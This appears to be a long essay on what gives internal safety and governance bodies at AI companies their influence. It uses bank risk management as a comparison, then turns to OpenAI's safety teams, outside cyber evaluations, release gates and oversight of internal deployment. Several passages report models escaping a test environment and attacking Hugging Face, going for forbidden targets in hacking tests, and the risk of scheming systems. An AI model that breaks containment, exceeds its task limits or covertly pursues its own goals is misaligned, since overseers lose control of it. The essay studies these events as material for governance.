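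The risk staff won acceptance for their numbers partly by compromising with the business units. In the mid-1990s the economic capital team concluded that some units were taking more risk than their past results showed, and proposed assigning them more capital. The fastest-growing unit objected and accused the team's head of a vendetta. After a two-year dispute the team left the bank. The next head came from the unit that had objected, and worked with a steering group that included the most powerful units. Their method was close to the industry average and required no radical change from any division. Everyone approved it in November 2002. The compromise probably reduced the risk staff's influence over capital, but it gave them a lasting part in how the bank measured success.

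Enthusiasts also gave up influence by confining themselves to what they could measure. Fraser's risk staff had no regular influence on major strategic decisions because they had defined their job to exclude such decisions. The risk chief at another bank, Bank A, left scenarios involving major economic change to the chief executive and the board. When Banks A and B suffered large losses in the financial crisis, their risk staff could defend themselves by pointing to this division of labour. A director at Bank B said that suggesting the board cut its risks had not been part of the job.

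Goethebank's risk officers were sceptics who used similar models for market and credit risk but spent more of their time on what might go wrong with the bank's strategy. The risk committees of its insurance division spent 15 to 30 minutes on quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes on special issues that nobody could quantify. At Bank E, which lends in emerging markets, a senior risk officer once turned down a loan to a sugar company with excellent finances because its business depended on US subsidies. By the officer's account, the subsidies later ended and the company failed.

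The sceptics joined strategic discussions before the bank made its decisions, and accepted some responsibility for the results. In doing so, they gave up the authority of complicated models and relied on their own experience, which is harder to check or pass on to a successor than a formula. At Goethebank, the strategy and control department preferred its familiar accounting figures to the risk team's calculations and kept economic capital out of performance measurement.

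Extensive risk modelling seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for risk officers to influence strategy at large banks. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes surveyed fifteen large international banks in 2006 and 2007 and identified eight chief risk officers who were highly involved in strategy. Four had extensive risk models, and the other four did not depend on such models. At one bank, the risk staff had advanced models but little say in strategy. The survey relied largely on the officers' own accounts of their involvement, which they may have exaggerated.

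The sceptics' success complicates the idea that influence comes from reducing uncertainty. An accepted model makes decisions easier by leaving executives less to disagree about, but the sceptics made decisions harder by questioning a plan's assumptions and describing futures in which it would fail. They may have gained influence by raising dangers the executives would have met anyway, and then helping them choose what to do. However, Bank E's deal-makers may have listened because large loans needed the risk officers' approval, and Goethebank's executives may have listened because they had recently made costly strategic mistakes.

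A body can combine approaches. Crawford and Jabbour (2023), in *The relationship between enterprise risk management and managerial judgement in decision-making*, reviewed 33 studies and concluded that combining measurements with qualitative evidence and people's interpretations is more likely to help managers than either approach alone, particularly when a problem has no obvious solution. Bank C's chief risk officer, an enthusiast for measurement, made a similar compromise during the financial crisis. Every morning at nine, the officer received a list of the nine positions that could each cost the bank half a billion in a quarter. The numbers had not gone through the bank's usual checks and might have been wrong, but checked figures would have arrived months later. The list helped the officer join the board's discussions, and by 2010 many people expected the officer to become chief executive.

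### Evaluations, risk reports and safety cases

Safety staff at AI companies often answer decision-makers' questions about a release with capability evaluations, risk reports and safety cases. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. A risk report combines such tests with evidence about safeguards and incidents to assess the overall risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

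| Document | Question it answers | What executives can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Could this model help someone cause serious harm? | Which safeguards the model needs |
| Risk report | How much risk remains with the safeguards in place? | Whether to accept that risk or reduce it first |
| Safety case | Why is this particular release safe enough? | Whether to launch, and under what conditions |

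An evaluation has influence mainly when something depends on the result. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group's view of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold affects which safeguards the company must show are working. If a model's score on a hacking test triggered no requirements, executives would have to work out for themselves what it meant.

Risk reports require more judgement, because someone has to weigh different kinds of evidence and decide how much the gaps matter. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make that judgement. A risk report can change a decision by showing that a safeguard is weaker than the product team believed, or that several small risks have a common cause.

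A safety case makes the conditions for a launch explicit. Suppose the safety case for the model in the earlier example depends on three assumptions: the filters block almost all harmful requests, few users can get around them, and the security team will quickly notice those who do. If each assumption has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Executives can decide whether that is enough, and the safety group can tell them which assumption another week of testing would help most. If the sales team later wants to offer a version without filters, the safety case no longer applies, and the sales team has to ask the safety group again.

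A bank can estimate credit card losses from a long record of defaults, but an AI developer has no comparable record of catastrophes caused by its models. An evaluation can show that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, but risk staff still have to judge how much the model would help a criminal. Safety groups will therefore probably have to work more like Goethebank's risk officers than Fraser's, even when their evaluations produce exact scores.

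### Uncertainty created by outside demands

Governments can also raise questions that executives cannot settle alone. *Roles of Risk Managers* (2019), a review of research on organisations and regulation, describes regulators as a possible source of uncertainty for companies. When a regulator demands new, complicated methods, risk managers can become "technical gatekeepers" who find out what the regulator wants and turn it into procedures for their colleagues. They gain power if nobody else in the company has that knowledge.

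In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during the preview. The request came out of conversations with two government offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. It concerned how the model could be misused. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

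A request like this leaves product staff unsure which customers the officials will accept, what evidence they will want and how long the preview will last. A safety group with good test results and regular contact with the officials could reduce each of these uncertainties. It could forecast which customers would be approved, so that sales staff didn't promise access the company couldn't give. It could also prevent some refusals by agreeing with the officials in advance on how to check customers, and limit the effect of others by having a restricted version of the model ready.

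The company could instead give this work to its lawyers or government relations staff, who would then gain much of the influence. Government approval also takes part of the decision away from everyone in the company. If officials choose the customers, the safety group's opinion of those customers matters less. The GPT-5.6 request gave an internal body a chance to gain influence, but it isn't evidence that one used that chance.

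Influence based on outside demands may also end when the demands do. During the financial crisis, the risk officers at Bank D used minimum capital requirements to gain a larger role in the bank's annual planning, but they knew that role could shrink again once capital was less constrained. In the survey of fifteen banks, Mikes also warned that relying too much on regulation can cost risk staff their credibility with the business. If a safety group can explain only what the government wants, executives have little reason to ask it about anything else.

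### When answers don't help

A body that only reports more danger adds to the uncertainty. If a safety group writes before every launch that the risks are serious and poorly understood, executives still have to choose a launch date and safeguards, and they learn nothing about how this model differs from the last one. In the earlier calculation, if the test result were always "possible danger", executives would still choose filters, with an expected value of 6, the same as with no test.

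Repeated warnings of this kind can also make colleagues avoid the group. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, report that many managers at NASA and elsewhere regarded risk management as the "business prevention department". A safety group should still report a danger it can't measure, but it can connect the warning to a decision by saying which test would resolve the uncertainty, how long that would take, and whether a limited release would be reasonable in the meantime.

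Executives may trust weak measurements too much. Dan Borge, who built an early and widely known bank risk model at Bankers Trust in the 1980s, later said that such models had given banks false confidence. According to Treasury & Risk's *More Viewpoints on Financial Reform* (2010), Borge believed that bankers felt safe taking more risk because they thought they were measuring and managing it in fine detail. Some of their products had become too complex for the models to measure.

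The same can happen with a capability evaluation. Suppose the test in the earlier example misses half of all dangerous models, and the executives trust it completely. The expected value of using it falls from 9.6 to 6.8, which is still better than always using the filters. If the test misses 80% of dangerous models, the value falls to about 5.1, and the company would do better without the test. But if influence is measured by how often a test changes the decision, this test has more influence than a perfect one, because the executives drop the filters 98% of the time instead of 90%.

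Executives can also be so sure a model is safe that they will launch it without filters whatever the test finds, and dismiss a bad result as a false alarm. Kaplan and Mikes studied many disasters and repeatedly found that people had information about the danger beforehand. Failing to act on ambiguous evidence was a bigger problem than failing to identify the risk. One reason is that people get used to warning signs, because each near miss makes the next one seem normal.

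In 2002, during a crisis in European insurance, Goethebank's risk staff produced economic capital figures showing that the insurance division's share portfolio was getting riskier. Managers acted only after the losses had appeared in the accounts. The head of the risk team then proposed using economic capital to monitor performance, since its figures had shown the trouble sooner. The strategy and control department replied that a careful reader could have learned a lot from the existing accounts. The team's head withdrew the proposal and left the bank.

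Failures can make executives more willing to listen. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory lost two Mars missions in 1999, one of them because some engineers had used feet and pounds while the agency required metric units. The laboratory then hired Gentry Lee, an experienced aerospace engineer, to oversee risk across its missions. Lee thought its engineers were overconfident because they had always been at the top of their class and were used to being right. He wanted each project to begin with a list of everything that could go wrong and a plan for each item.

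Fraser Bank and Goethebank had also built up their risk staff after painful losses. A safety group has a harder task at an AI company whose launches have all gone well, because the executives may not think they have a question for it to answer.

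## Expertise the company cannot replace

Executives with a question about a model's risks may not need their own safety group to answer it, because they could ask an outside laboratory or the engineers who built the model. Being hard to replace was associated with power in the breweries and packaging factories, but made no clear difference in the Israeli clinics.

Expertise that is hard to replace should matter most when a group asks for something expensive. Suppose a safety group wants changes that would cost $10 million, and each week of delay costs $5 million. If another credible team could assess the model in a week for $1 million, bypassing the group would cost $6 million, and the executives might try it. If finding and briefing another team took eight weeks, bypassing the group would cost more than $40 million, and the executives would do better to make the changes.

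Executives gain nothing by replacing a governance group if the new team asks for the same changes. A group that is easy to replace can therefore still be hard to ignore, provided any competent tester would reach the same conclusions. Groups whose conclusions rest on judgement are more vulnerable to being replaced, because executives can look for someone who judges differently.

### What makes a body hard to replace

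Few people can tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or attack a well-defended network. A company can hire these people from competitors, pay a contractor, or automate part of the work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of how the company prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release, reports that automated attacks had already helped find ways past an earlier model's safeguards. But automated tests go out of date. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI's staff were concerned that the training data had included test material, so they built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. A company that had automated the old test and let its specialists go could not have told whether the perfect score was reliable.

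Knowledge of the company's own models takes time to acquire. Staff who have tested several generations of them know which test results tend to hold up in use and which safeguards failed last time. A new hire or contractor has to learn this on the job. The researchers who trained the model would be better replacements because they already know it well, but they would be judging their own product.

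Access to unreleased systems can make a group indispensable for a few weeks, because only people who can use the model before launch can say what it does. This advantage is the easiest to remove, because management grants the access and can give it to another team or an outside evaluator within a day.

A group may also have credibility with outsiders that the company lacks. Customers and officials may trust a well-known scientist's assessment more than an equally careful one by an unknown employee. Management can recruit another well-known scientist or publish an outside evaluator's results, but recruiting is harder after a public resignation because candidates will want to know why their predecessor left.

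The law may require someone in a named role to do the work. Under EU data protection law, for example, companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people must appoint a data protection officer, and they cannot dismiss the officer for doing the job. Management can't automate the post or leave it empty. But it can choose whom to appoint, including an outside contractor, so the requirement protects the role more than any particular team.

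### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive. Zeff reported in Wired that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. The disputed Financial Times report about the Preparedness team followed in August. It dated the team's end to late July, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

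An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report and said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), a corrected version of an earlier story, reports that the only change was the removal of Dylan Scandinaro as the team's head. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. As Constantin points out, neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the separate risk areas.

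Specialists have more bargaining power when they might object or resign together than when they act one at a time. If one of ten evaluators leaves, the other nine can cover the work for a while, but if all ten leave, nobody remains to train their replacements, and the company loses far more than ten times as much. OpenAI's staff showed this power in November 2023, when most of them threatened to quit over Sam Altman's dismissal. Spreading specialists among teams probably weakens it, partly because people with different managers may not learn that they share a concern.

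Each specialist keeps some power even when acting alone, because a biologist can't take over a cybersecurity assessment. Objections that rest on combined concerns from several areas are harder to sustain. A model might be slightly worrying in three areas at once, and each area's leader might reasonably decide that it was acceptable. Someone has to assess the combined risk, and at OpenAI that now seems to be Jain, who is also responsible for the rest of the safety work.

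OpenAI argues that the arrangement brings safety staff closer to the decisions. In the memo that Zeff saw, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever. Chen told Wired that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, company president Greg Brockman also argued that the restructuring would integrate research, safety and security more deeply with model development.

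A cybersecurity specialist who works alongside the people training a model can ask for changes while they are still easy to make, whereas a separate team might first see the problem in a finished product. But the specialist then has more influence within that team and less across the rest of the company. In the Hugging Face incident, the models were taking a hacking test, the barriers around the test failed, and the models went beyond the limits of their task. A specialist in only one of these areas could have missed how they combined.

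OpenAI's staff did combine them afterwards, by placing tempting, forbidden targets near the hardest tasks from the same hacking test. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for those targets in 56% of trials when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. The new structure didn't prevent this work, whoever organised it.

The assessments still had consequences after the reorganisation. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company had paused some training for two weeks after the incident, held back a large training run until 28 August, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. This counts against the view that the reorganisation left the specialists without influence. However, the executives had their own reasons for caution after a recent public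 failure, and they might have delayed Astra under any structure. A better test would be whether specialists can postpone a launch when nothing has recently gone wrong.

### The end of Superalignment in 2024

OpenAI had broken up a prominent safety team before. In 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. When both left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved it almost at once, as Lawfare recounts. The Decoder reported that the team's work would become part of general safety research under John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Schulman left for Anthropic that August.

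Few people could have replaced Sutskever and Leike, but this did not protect the team. A company does not need to replace experts if it can manage without their work, and OpenAI could release its next model without solving a problem that the team expected to arise years later.

The Preparedness team was in a stronger position because OpenAI's own framework calls for an assessment of each major model. The company could move that work between teams, but it couldn't drop it without breaking or rewriting its rules. This may explain why the 2026 dispute was about who did the work, while the 2024 dispute was about whether OpenAI still took the problem seriously. Lawfare thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer did. The Decoder also considered that people might have overestimated how soon such systems would arrive, though Schulman had recently said they might be two or three years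 away.

Some oversight remained after OpenAI dissolved the team, as the company announced a new safety committee less than ten days later (Morris, 2024). A committee can review the researchers' findings but can't easily do the research. A former researcher interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of highly capable future AI had left by August 2024.

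### Outside evaluators

Management can also have outside evaluators do the work. The UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) how OpenAI's models performed on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weakness.

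The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a specialist security firm helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

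An executive could use such results to argue that OpenAI needs fewer cybersecurity evaluators of its own. The institute had most of what makes an internal team hard to replace, because it has scarce skills and more credibility with outsiders than an employee does, and OpenAI had given it a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before launch.

The institute could not have replaced the whole team, however. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do but not how well the safeguards stop them. Someone at OpenAI still has to find that out before a launch. The institute also depends on OpenAI for early access, and it plans to test other developers' models, so OpenAI cannot count on the institute's staff being available before every launch.

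Inside the company, the same results could strengthen the safety staff. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical, and the institute said its findings supported that view. A product manager who suspected the company's evaluators of exaggerating would have to explain why a government laboratory agreed with them. The staff's judgment becomes harder to dismiss, even though the staff are easier to replace now that someone else can do part of their work.

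They may also become more necessary for interpreting test results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports results that look less alarming. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges in Irregular's main set, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. Managers could quote whichever results suited them, Irregular's for reassurance or the institute's to argue for a delay. The tests measured different things, so executives need someone who knows the model and both methods to tell them which result bears on the launch.

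How outside evaluators affect the safety group's influence probably depends largely on who commissions them. If the safety group chooses the questions and receives the answers, it gains extra capacity and an independent source of evidence. If product managers do the commissioning, they can use the evaluator to bypass the safety group, and an evaluator that wants more business may hesitate to report findings they won't like.

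Outside tests also become less useful as models improve. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Two models have now broken in on every attempt, so the range can't show whether the next one is more capable. A company that relied on it would soon need someone to design a harder test.

### The danger of depending on individuals

The main objection to building influence on rare expertise is that the company then depends on a few people who can leave, keep their knowledge to themselves, or make mistakes that nobody else can notice.

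Suppose only one employee can run a company's biological risk tests, and that person has a 25% chance of leaving in any year. The company then has a 25% chance of losing the ability to run the tests. If three employees could run them and each left independently, the chance of losing all three within a year would be 0.25³, or about 1.6%. But safety staff often don't leave independently, because a disagreement with management or a reorganisation can affect everyone at once. Sutskever and Leike went together, and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, told colleagues of a plan to leave in the same week as Heidecke. The risk of losing all three experts is therefore higher than 1.6%, which makes written knowledge more valuable.

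Knowledge hoarding is harder to recognise among AI evaluators than it was in Crozier's tobacco factories, where maintenance workers destroyed the instructions, because evaluators have good reasons for secrecy. A test loses its value if its questions get into a model's training data, and details of a biological risk test could be dangerous. An expert who wants to remain indispensable can cite the same reasons for sharing nothing. A reasonable compromise is to restrict the material to a few named colleagues, including at least one who didn't design the test.

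Errors are likely even with several experts involved. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start on Zero Energy, and that no security team was watching the simulated network. Outside reviewers had checked the range's design. A lone evaluator working to a launch deadline would have fewer chances to find such an error, and colleagues who couldn't follow the method would have to take the result on trust.

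Defenders of specialist bodies can reply that a company should depend on the function rather than on particular people. Airlines can't fly without pilots, but any qualified pilot can take over from one who is ill. Similarly, a company could require an expert assessment before every major release and ensure that several people can do it.

According to strategic contingencies theory, written procedures make a department easier to replace. If the evaluators document everything, management might give the documents to someone cheaper. This risk is smaller when the work keeps changing, because documentation mainly helps people repeat past work. A newcomer would not have learned from the ExploitBench instructions that Astra's perfect score was suspect, or how to build the next test. A group that keeps designing new tests therefore remains useful.

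A second, more serious difficulty is that if individuals are replaceable, executives can replace the ones who object. An assessment would still precede every launch, but more compliant people would write it. The arrangement therefore works only if the people whose launches are under review can't choose the replacements alone.

### Staffing, records and succession

A company can begin by training at least two people, preferably with different managers, to run each important test. A small developer that cannot afford this can ask an outside evaluator to learn the method and stand in when necessary. A large developer that places its specialists in separate product and research teams should keep a few people whose job is to compare risks across all the teams. That would preserve some of the early access that OpenAI wants without leaving the whole comparison to one busy executive.

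The most useful records explain judgements as well as procedures. Evaluators should write down why they chose a danger threshold, which tests they abandoned, what they disagreed about, and what would change their minds. A colleague who didn't design the test should then try to repeat it from the notes. If the colleague can't, the company learns that it depends on the test's designer while the designer is still there to help.

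A deputy also needs practice before taking over, and could get it by leading the assessment of a minor release each year, with the usual head available for questions. In July 2026, OpenAI could immediately name Jain interim head of safety systems because Jain had led safety teams there before. By August the company was calling Jain its head of safety. When a head leaves, the company could postpone any major release until a qualified successor has read the evidence and either endorsed the assessment or recorded an objection. Executives would then have a reason to find a successor quickly, and they would no longer save time by removing a difficult expert just before a launch.

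## A central place in the path to release

Experts who are hard to replace still have little influence if their company consults them only after making the important decisions. How central a governance body is to an AI company's work depends largely on which stages it reviews, from the decision to train a model to the changes made after release.

### From the decision to train to later changes

A company building a model that can work on software projects for days at a time makes many of the choices that determine the model's risks long before customers see it.

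| Stage | What a review can still change | What a change costs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to train | The model's size, its data, the skills it will learn | Planning time |
| Training | Whether to continue, what training rewards, how isolated the model is | Idle computers, perhaps a lost training run |
| Internal use | Which employees use the model, and with what tools and data | Interrupted work |
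| Public release | The date, the customers, the filters | Lost sales and broken promises |
| Later changes | New tools, further training, wider access | Disruption for customers |

Changes usually get harder to make at each stage. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, therefore recommends doing risk work before the final training run, when it is least burdensome. But the evidence is better later, because a safety group can only argue from earlier models before training and has test results by launch week.

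Suppose the model might have a defect that would cost the company $20 million if it reached customers. Preventing it before training costs $1 million, repairing it after training costs $12 million, and repairing it in launch week costs $25 million because it delays the launch. In launch week, executives who consider only the company's costs will launch with the defect, however good the safety group's evidence is. They would repair it if they also counted harm to other people and valued that harm at more than $5 million.

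Early prevention is the cheaper choice only when the chance of the defect is above about 8%. At a 20% chance, waiting for a test after training costs 0.2 × $12 million = $2.4 million on average, compared with $1 million for prevention. At a 4% chance, waiting costs only $0.48 million. A safety group therefore needs a say both before training, to address likely problems, and after training, to address problems that only a test can reveal.

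Companies' policies broadly follow this logic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it lists include tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, and a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this.

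OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. Before employees can use the model outside its isolated research environment, staff test whether it behaves as its developers intend and how easily they can monitor it. Before a public release, they run more tests, re-examine warnings from internal use and, for the most capable models, bring in outside testers.

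The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. OpenAI thus requires a review at every boundary between stages, but the group's participation seems to be optional. If the group reviews only the decisions referred to it, the people who make the referrals largely determine how central it is.

A model keeps changing after release, as the company trains it further, connects it to new tools and offers it to new customers. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI says it will document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. For models under EU rules, it will update the model's report after a serious incident or if further training materially changes what the model can do. It also considers an update every six months for its most capable models,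 but will not consider one necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception could apply often at a company with frequent releases, even though many customers may keep using the older model.

### How many teams need the body's work

To estimate a safety group's pervasiveness, one can list the teams that use its findings in their own work. The training team needs to know whether it can continue a run, and the security team needs to know how strong the protections around the model must be. Product managers need to know which features they can offer. Lawyers need test results for the reports that regulators require.

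A group that only writes memos to the chief executive has only one reader. If it gives the same findings to each of these teams in a form they can use, more people will notice when the findings are late and object if executives propose to cut the group's budget.

Immediacy depends on how soon other people's work would stop if the group stopped working. A company might carry on for months without its ethics committee's annual report, but expensive computers stand idle within hours if the training team can't resume a paused run until it has the safety group's test results.

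A company can create immediacy by requiring the group's signature before anything proceeds, but it can't create pervasiveness by rule, because that depends on other teams finding the group's work useful. A group that can halt a launch but tells nobody anything new about the model is like a brewery department whose work was urgent but predictable. It will probably have less influence than its power to block a launch would imply, and product managers will have good reason to look for a way around it.

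### Advice on request, mandatory review and enforced gates

Under the loosest arrangement, teams ask for advice when they want it. This takes few resources, and teams may speak more freely to an adviser who can't block them. But teams can avoid asking when they expect an unwelcome answer, and they have no reason to ask about a risk they haven't noticed. The adviser therefore tends to see projects from teams that were already careful.

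A mandatory review formally removes that choice. Company policy requires the team to submit its model, so the body sees careless projects as well as cautious ones. But the team can still launch without a review if it forgets, misreads the policy or decides that the policy doesn't apply, and the company may find out only later.

Building the release gate into the deployment system, the software that makes a model available to users, prevents most of these omissions. A reviewer approves a particular version of the model for particular users and tools, and the system stores the approval. When an engineer tries to deploy the model, the system blocks any request that doesn't match the approval. A team needs a new approval if it trains the model further, because that creates a new version, or if it wants to give the model access to customers' email.

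Such a gate needs an emergency override for cases such as a new version that fixes a security flaw attackers are already using. The system can require two senior people to authorise the override and notify the governance body at once. The company must decide who has the formal authority to sign or override, and the software can only enforce that decision.

An enforced gate guarantees that a release has been approved, but a hurried reviewer can approve a bad release as easily under a gate as under a written policy alone. The gate also has no effect on copies of the model that run on another company's systems, which is a serious gap for an AI developer with large commercial partners.

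### What practitioners have described

For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people between July and September 2023. The interviewees worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight reported having a board that reviewed algorithms, including all four in health care and both at finance companies.

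Five of these boards could decide whether a project went ahead. The other three, in government, technology and health care, had no such power. Of these three, the health care board looked at projects only when developers asked. Interviewees described enforcement as a major challenge, especially where the board couldn't make the decision.

The finance boards came closest to a central position. They reviewed every model, with more scrutiny for riskier ones, and members served on them as part of their jobs. Five of the other boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee found it hard to get timely work from people whose main duties came first. Ten interviewees said a governance programme needs integration with existing bodies or methods to succeed, while six said it needs support from leaders. In finance, companies could add AI to a risk review that their staff already expected.

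The sample is small, and most of it came from outside the companies that build the largest AI models. The interviewees struggled to say what success would mean for a board. Some organisations counted reviews and approvals, which measure activity rather than influence. Hadley and colleagues conclude that such boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but they relied on practitioners' impressions and did not compare decisions made with and without a board.

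Two earlier studies looked at staff who had to raise concerns without a secure place in the process. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 industry practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). They found that companies often acted only after bad publicity or regulatory pressure, and that much of the work depended on individuals who did it on top of their official jobs.

Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), mostly staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to express their concerns in the metrics the companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to hear about projects. They took considerable personal risks when they raised problems, particularly if they came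 from marginalised backgrounds.

Product managers might describe the same disputes differently, and both studies are old by industry standards, but the studies help explain why a place in the release process matters. Without one, an ethics specialist has to persuade each team separately, and every objection uses up some goodwill. Where policy requires a review, raising objections is an ordinary part of the specialist's job, and a reorganisation is less likely to end their access to projects.

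### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, whose job was to review new models for major risks before public release. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode in 2024. According to the NZ Herald, he had heard from others that Microsoft lacked the board's approval, and he thought safety procedures such as the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. Madhyamam Online reports that the company confirmed GPT-4's use after a New Yorker investigation, and that it had run the test against OpenAI's advice.

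OpenAI's directors were poorly informed as well. Sam Altman didn't mention the test at a board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account of OpenAI, adds that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

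The joint board evidently didn't approve everything it received, so it was more than a formality. But the review was required only by rule, and nothing technical stopped Microsoft from running the model without the board's approval. Microsoft's staff may also have thought of the trial as a test rather than a release, although the difference was slight for the people in India who were using the search engine.

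Two changes would have made the safety board harder to bypass. OpenAI could have supplied new models only if Microsoft's systems checked for the board's approval before serving them to anyone outside the two companies. The board could also have sent its decisions straight to OpenAI's directors, who would then have known that it had approved one improvement out of three. Microsoft could still have broken the agreement, but only knowingly, and OpenAI's directors would have been more likely to find out.

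### Internal use before release

OpenAI meant to release the model in the Bing test. But when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the main one was a research model that the company didn't plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞. Even a perfect review before public release would have made no difference, because nobody was going to submit that model for one.

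Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. They expect AI companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, because the companies want these systems to do the work of AI researchers, whose labour is scarce and valuable. A company may also keep its best systems from customers to stay ahead of competitors. Some systems might then only ever be used inside the company.

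The report focuses on two dangers. A company might unknowingly let a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, help design its successors. Or the company might use rapid internal progress to gain power without governments or the public noticing. Both could happen without a public release. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also describes risks as emerging during development, before release.

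Companies have only partly moved their rules to this earlier point. The processes in OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework apply to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. That rule works only if staff measure the model's capabilities during training. If they first ran the test before launch, they would learn weeks too late that the model had needed those safeguards.

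Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Together they would use technical monitoring and human review to supervise decisions about internal use and to enforce the company's safety policy and its rules on who may use which systems. The company would test a system for scheming before employees used it, give people different levels of access according to need, and share a description of the system with selected staff and government agencies.

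Two bodies make sense if the team does the daily work and the board handles the harder decisions. For example, the team could approve an engineer's request to use a new model for debugging and monitor what the model does, while the board could decide whether the model may change the code that trains its successor. A team that works beside researchers every day will see more than a board that meets monthly, but it may come to share the researchers' impatience. The board should therefore be able to examine a sample of the team's approvals.

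The proposal draws on rules for materials such as pesticides and dangerous biological agents, which governments regulate before anyone sells them. The comparison supports restricting internal access, but it doesn't show that the two bodies would work in an AI company. Researchers there may try hundreds of variants of a model in a week, too many for a committee to approve individually.

A more practical rule would have the safety group approve the conditions in which models are used. Researchers could run any variant in an isolated environment the group had already checked, and would need a new review only to give a model internet access, connect it to company systems or offer it to more employees. OpenAI has a review at a similar point, before its models leave their isolated environment. This arrangement gives the safety group an important role in research without requiring it to approve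 every experiment, but it depends on the isolation holding, which it failed to do in July.

### Delay, volume and split projects

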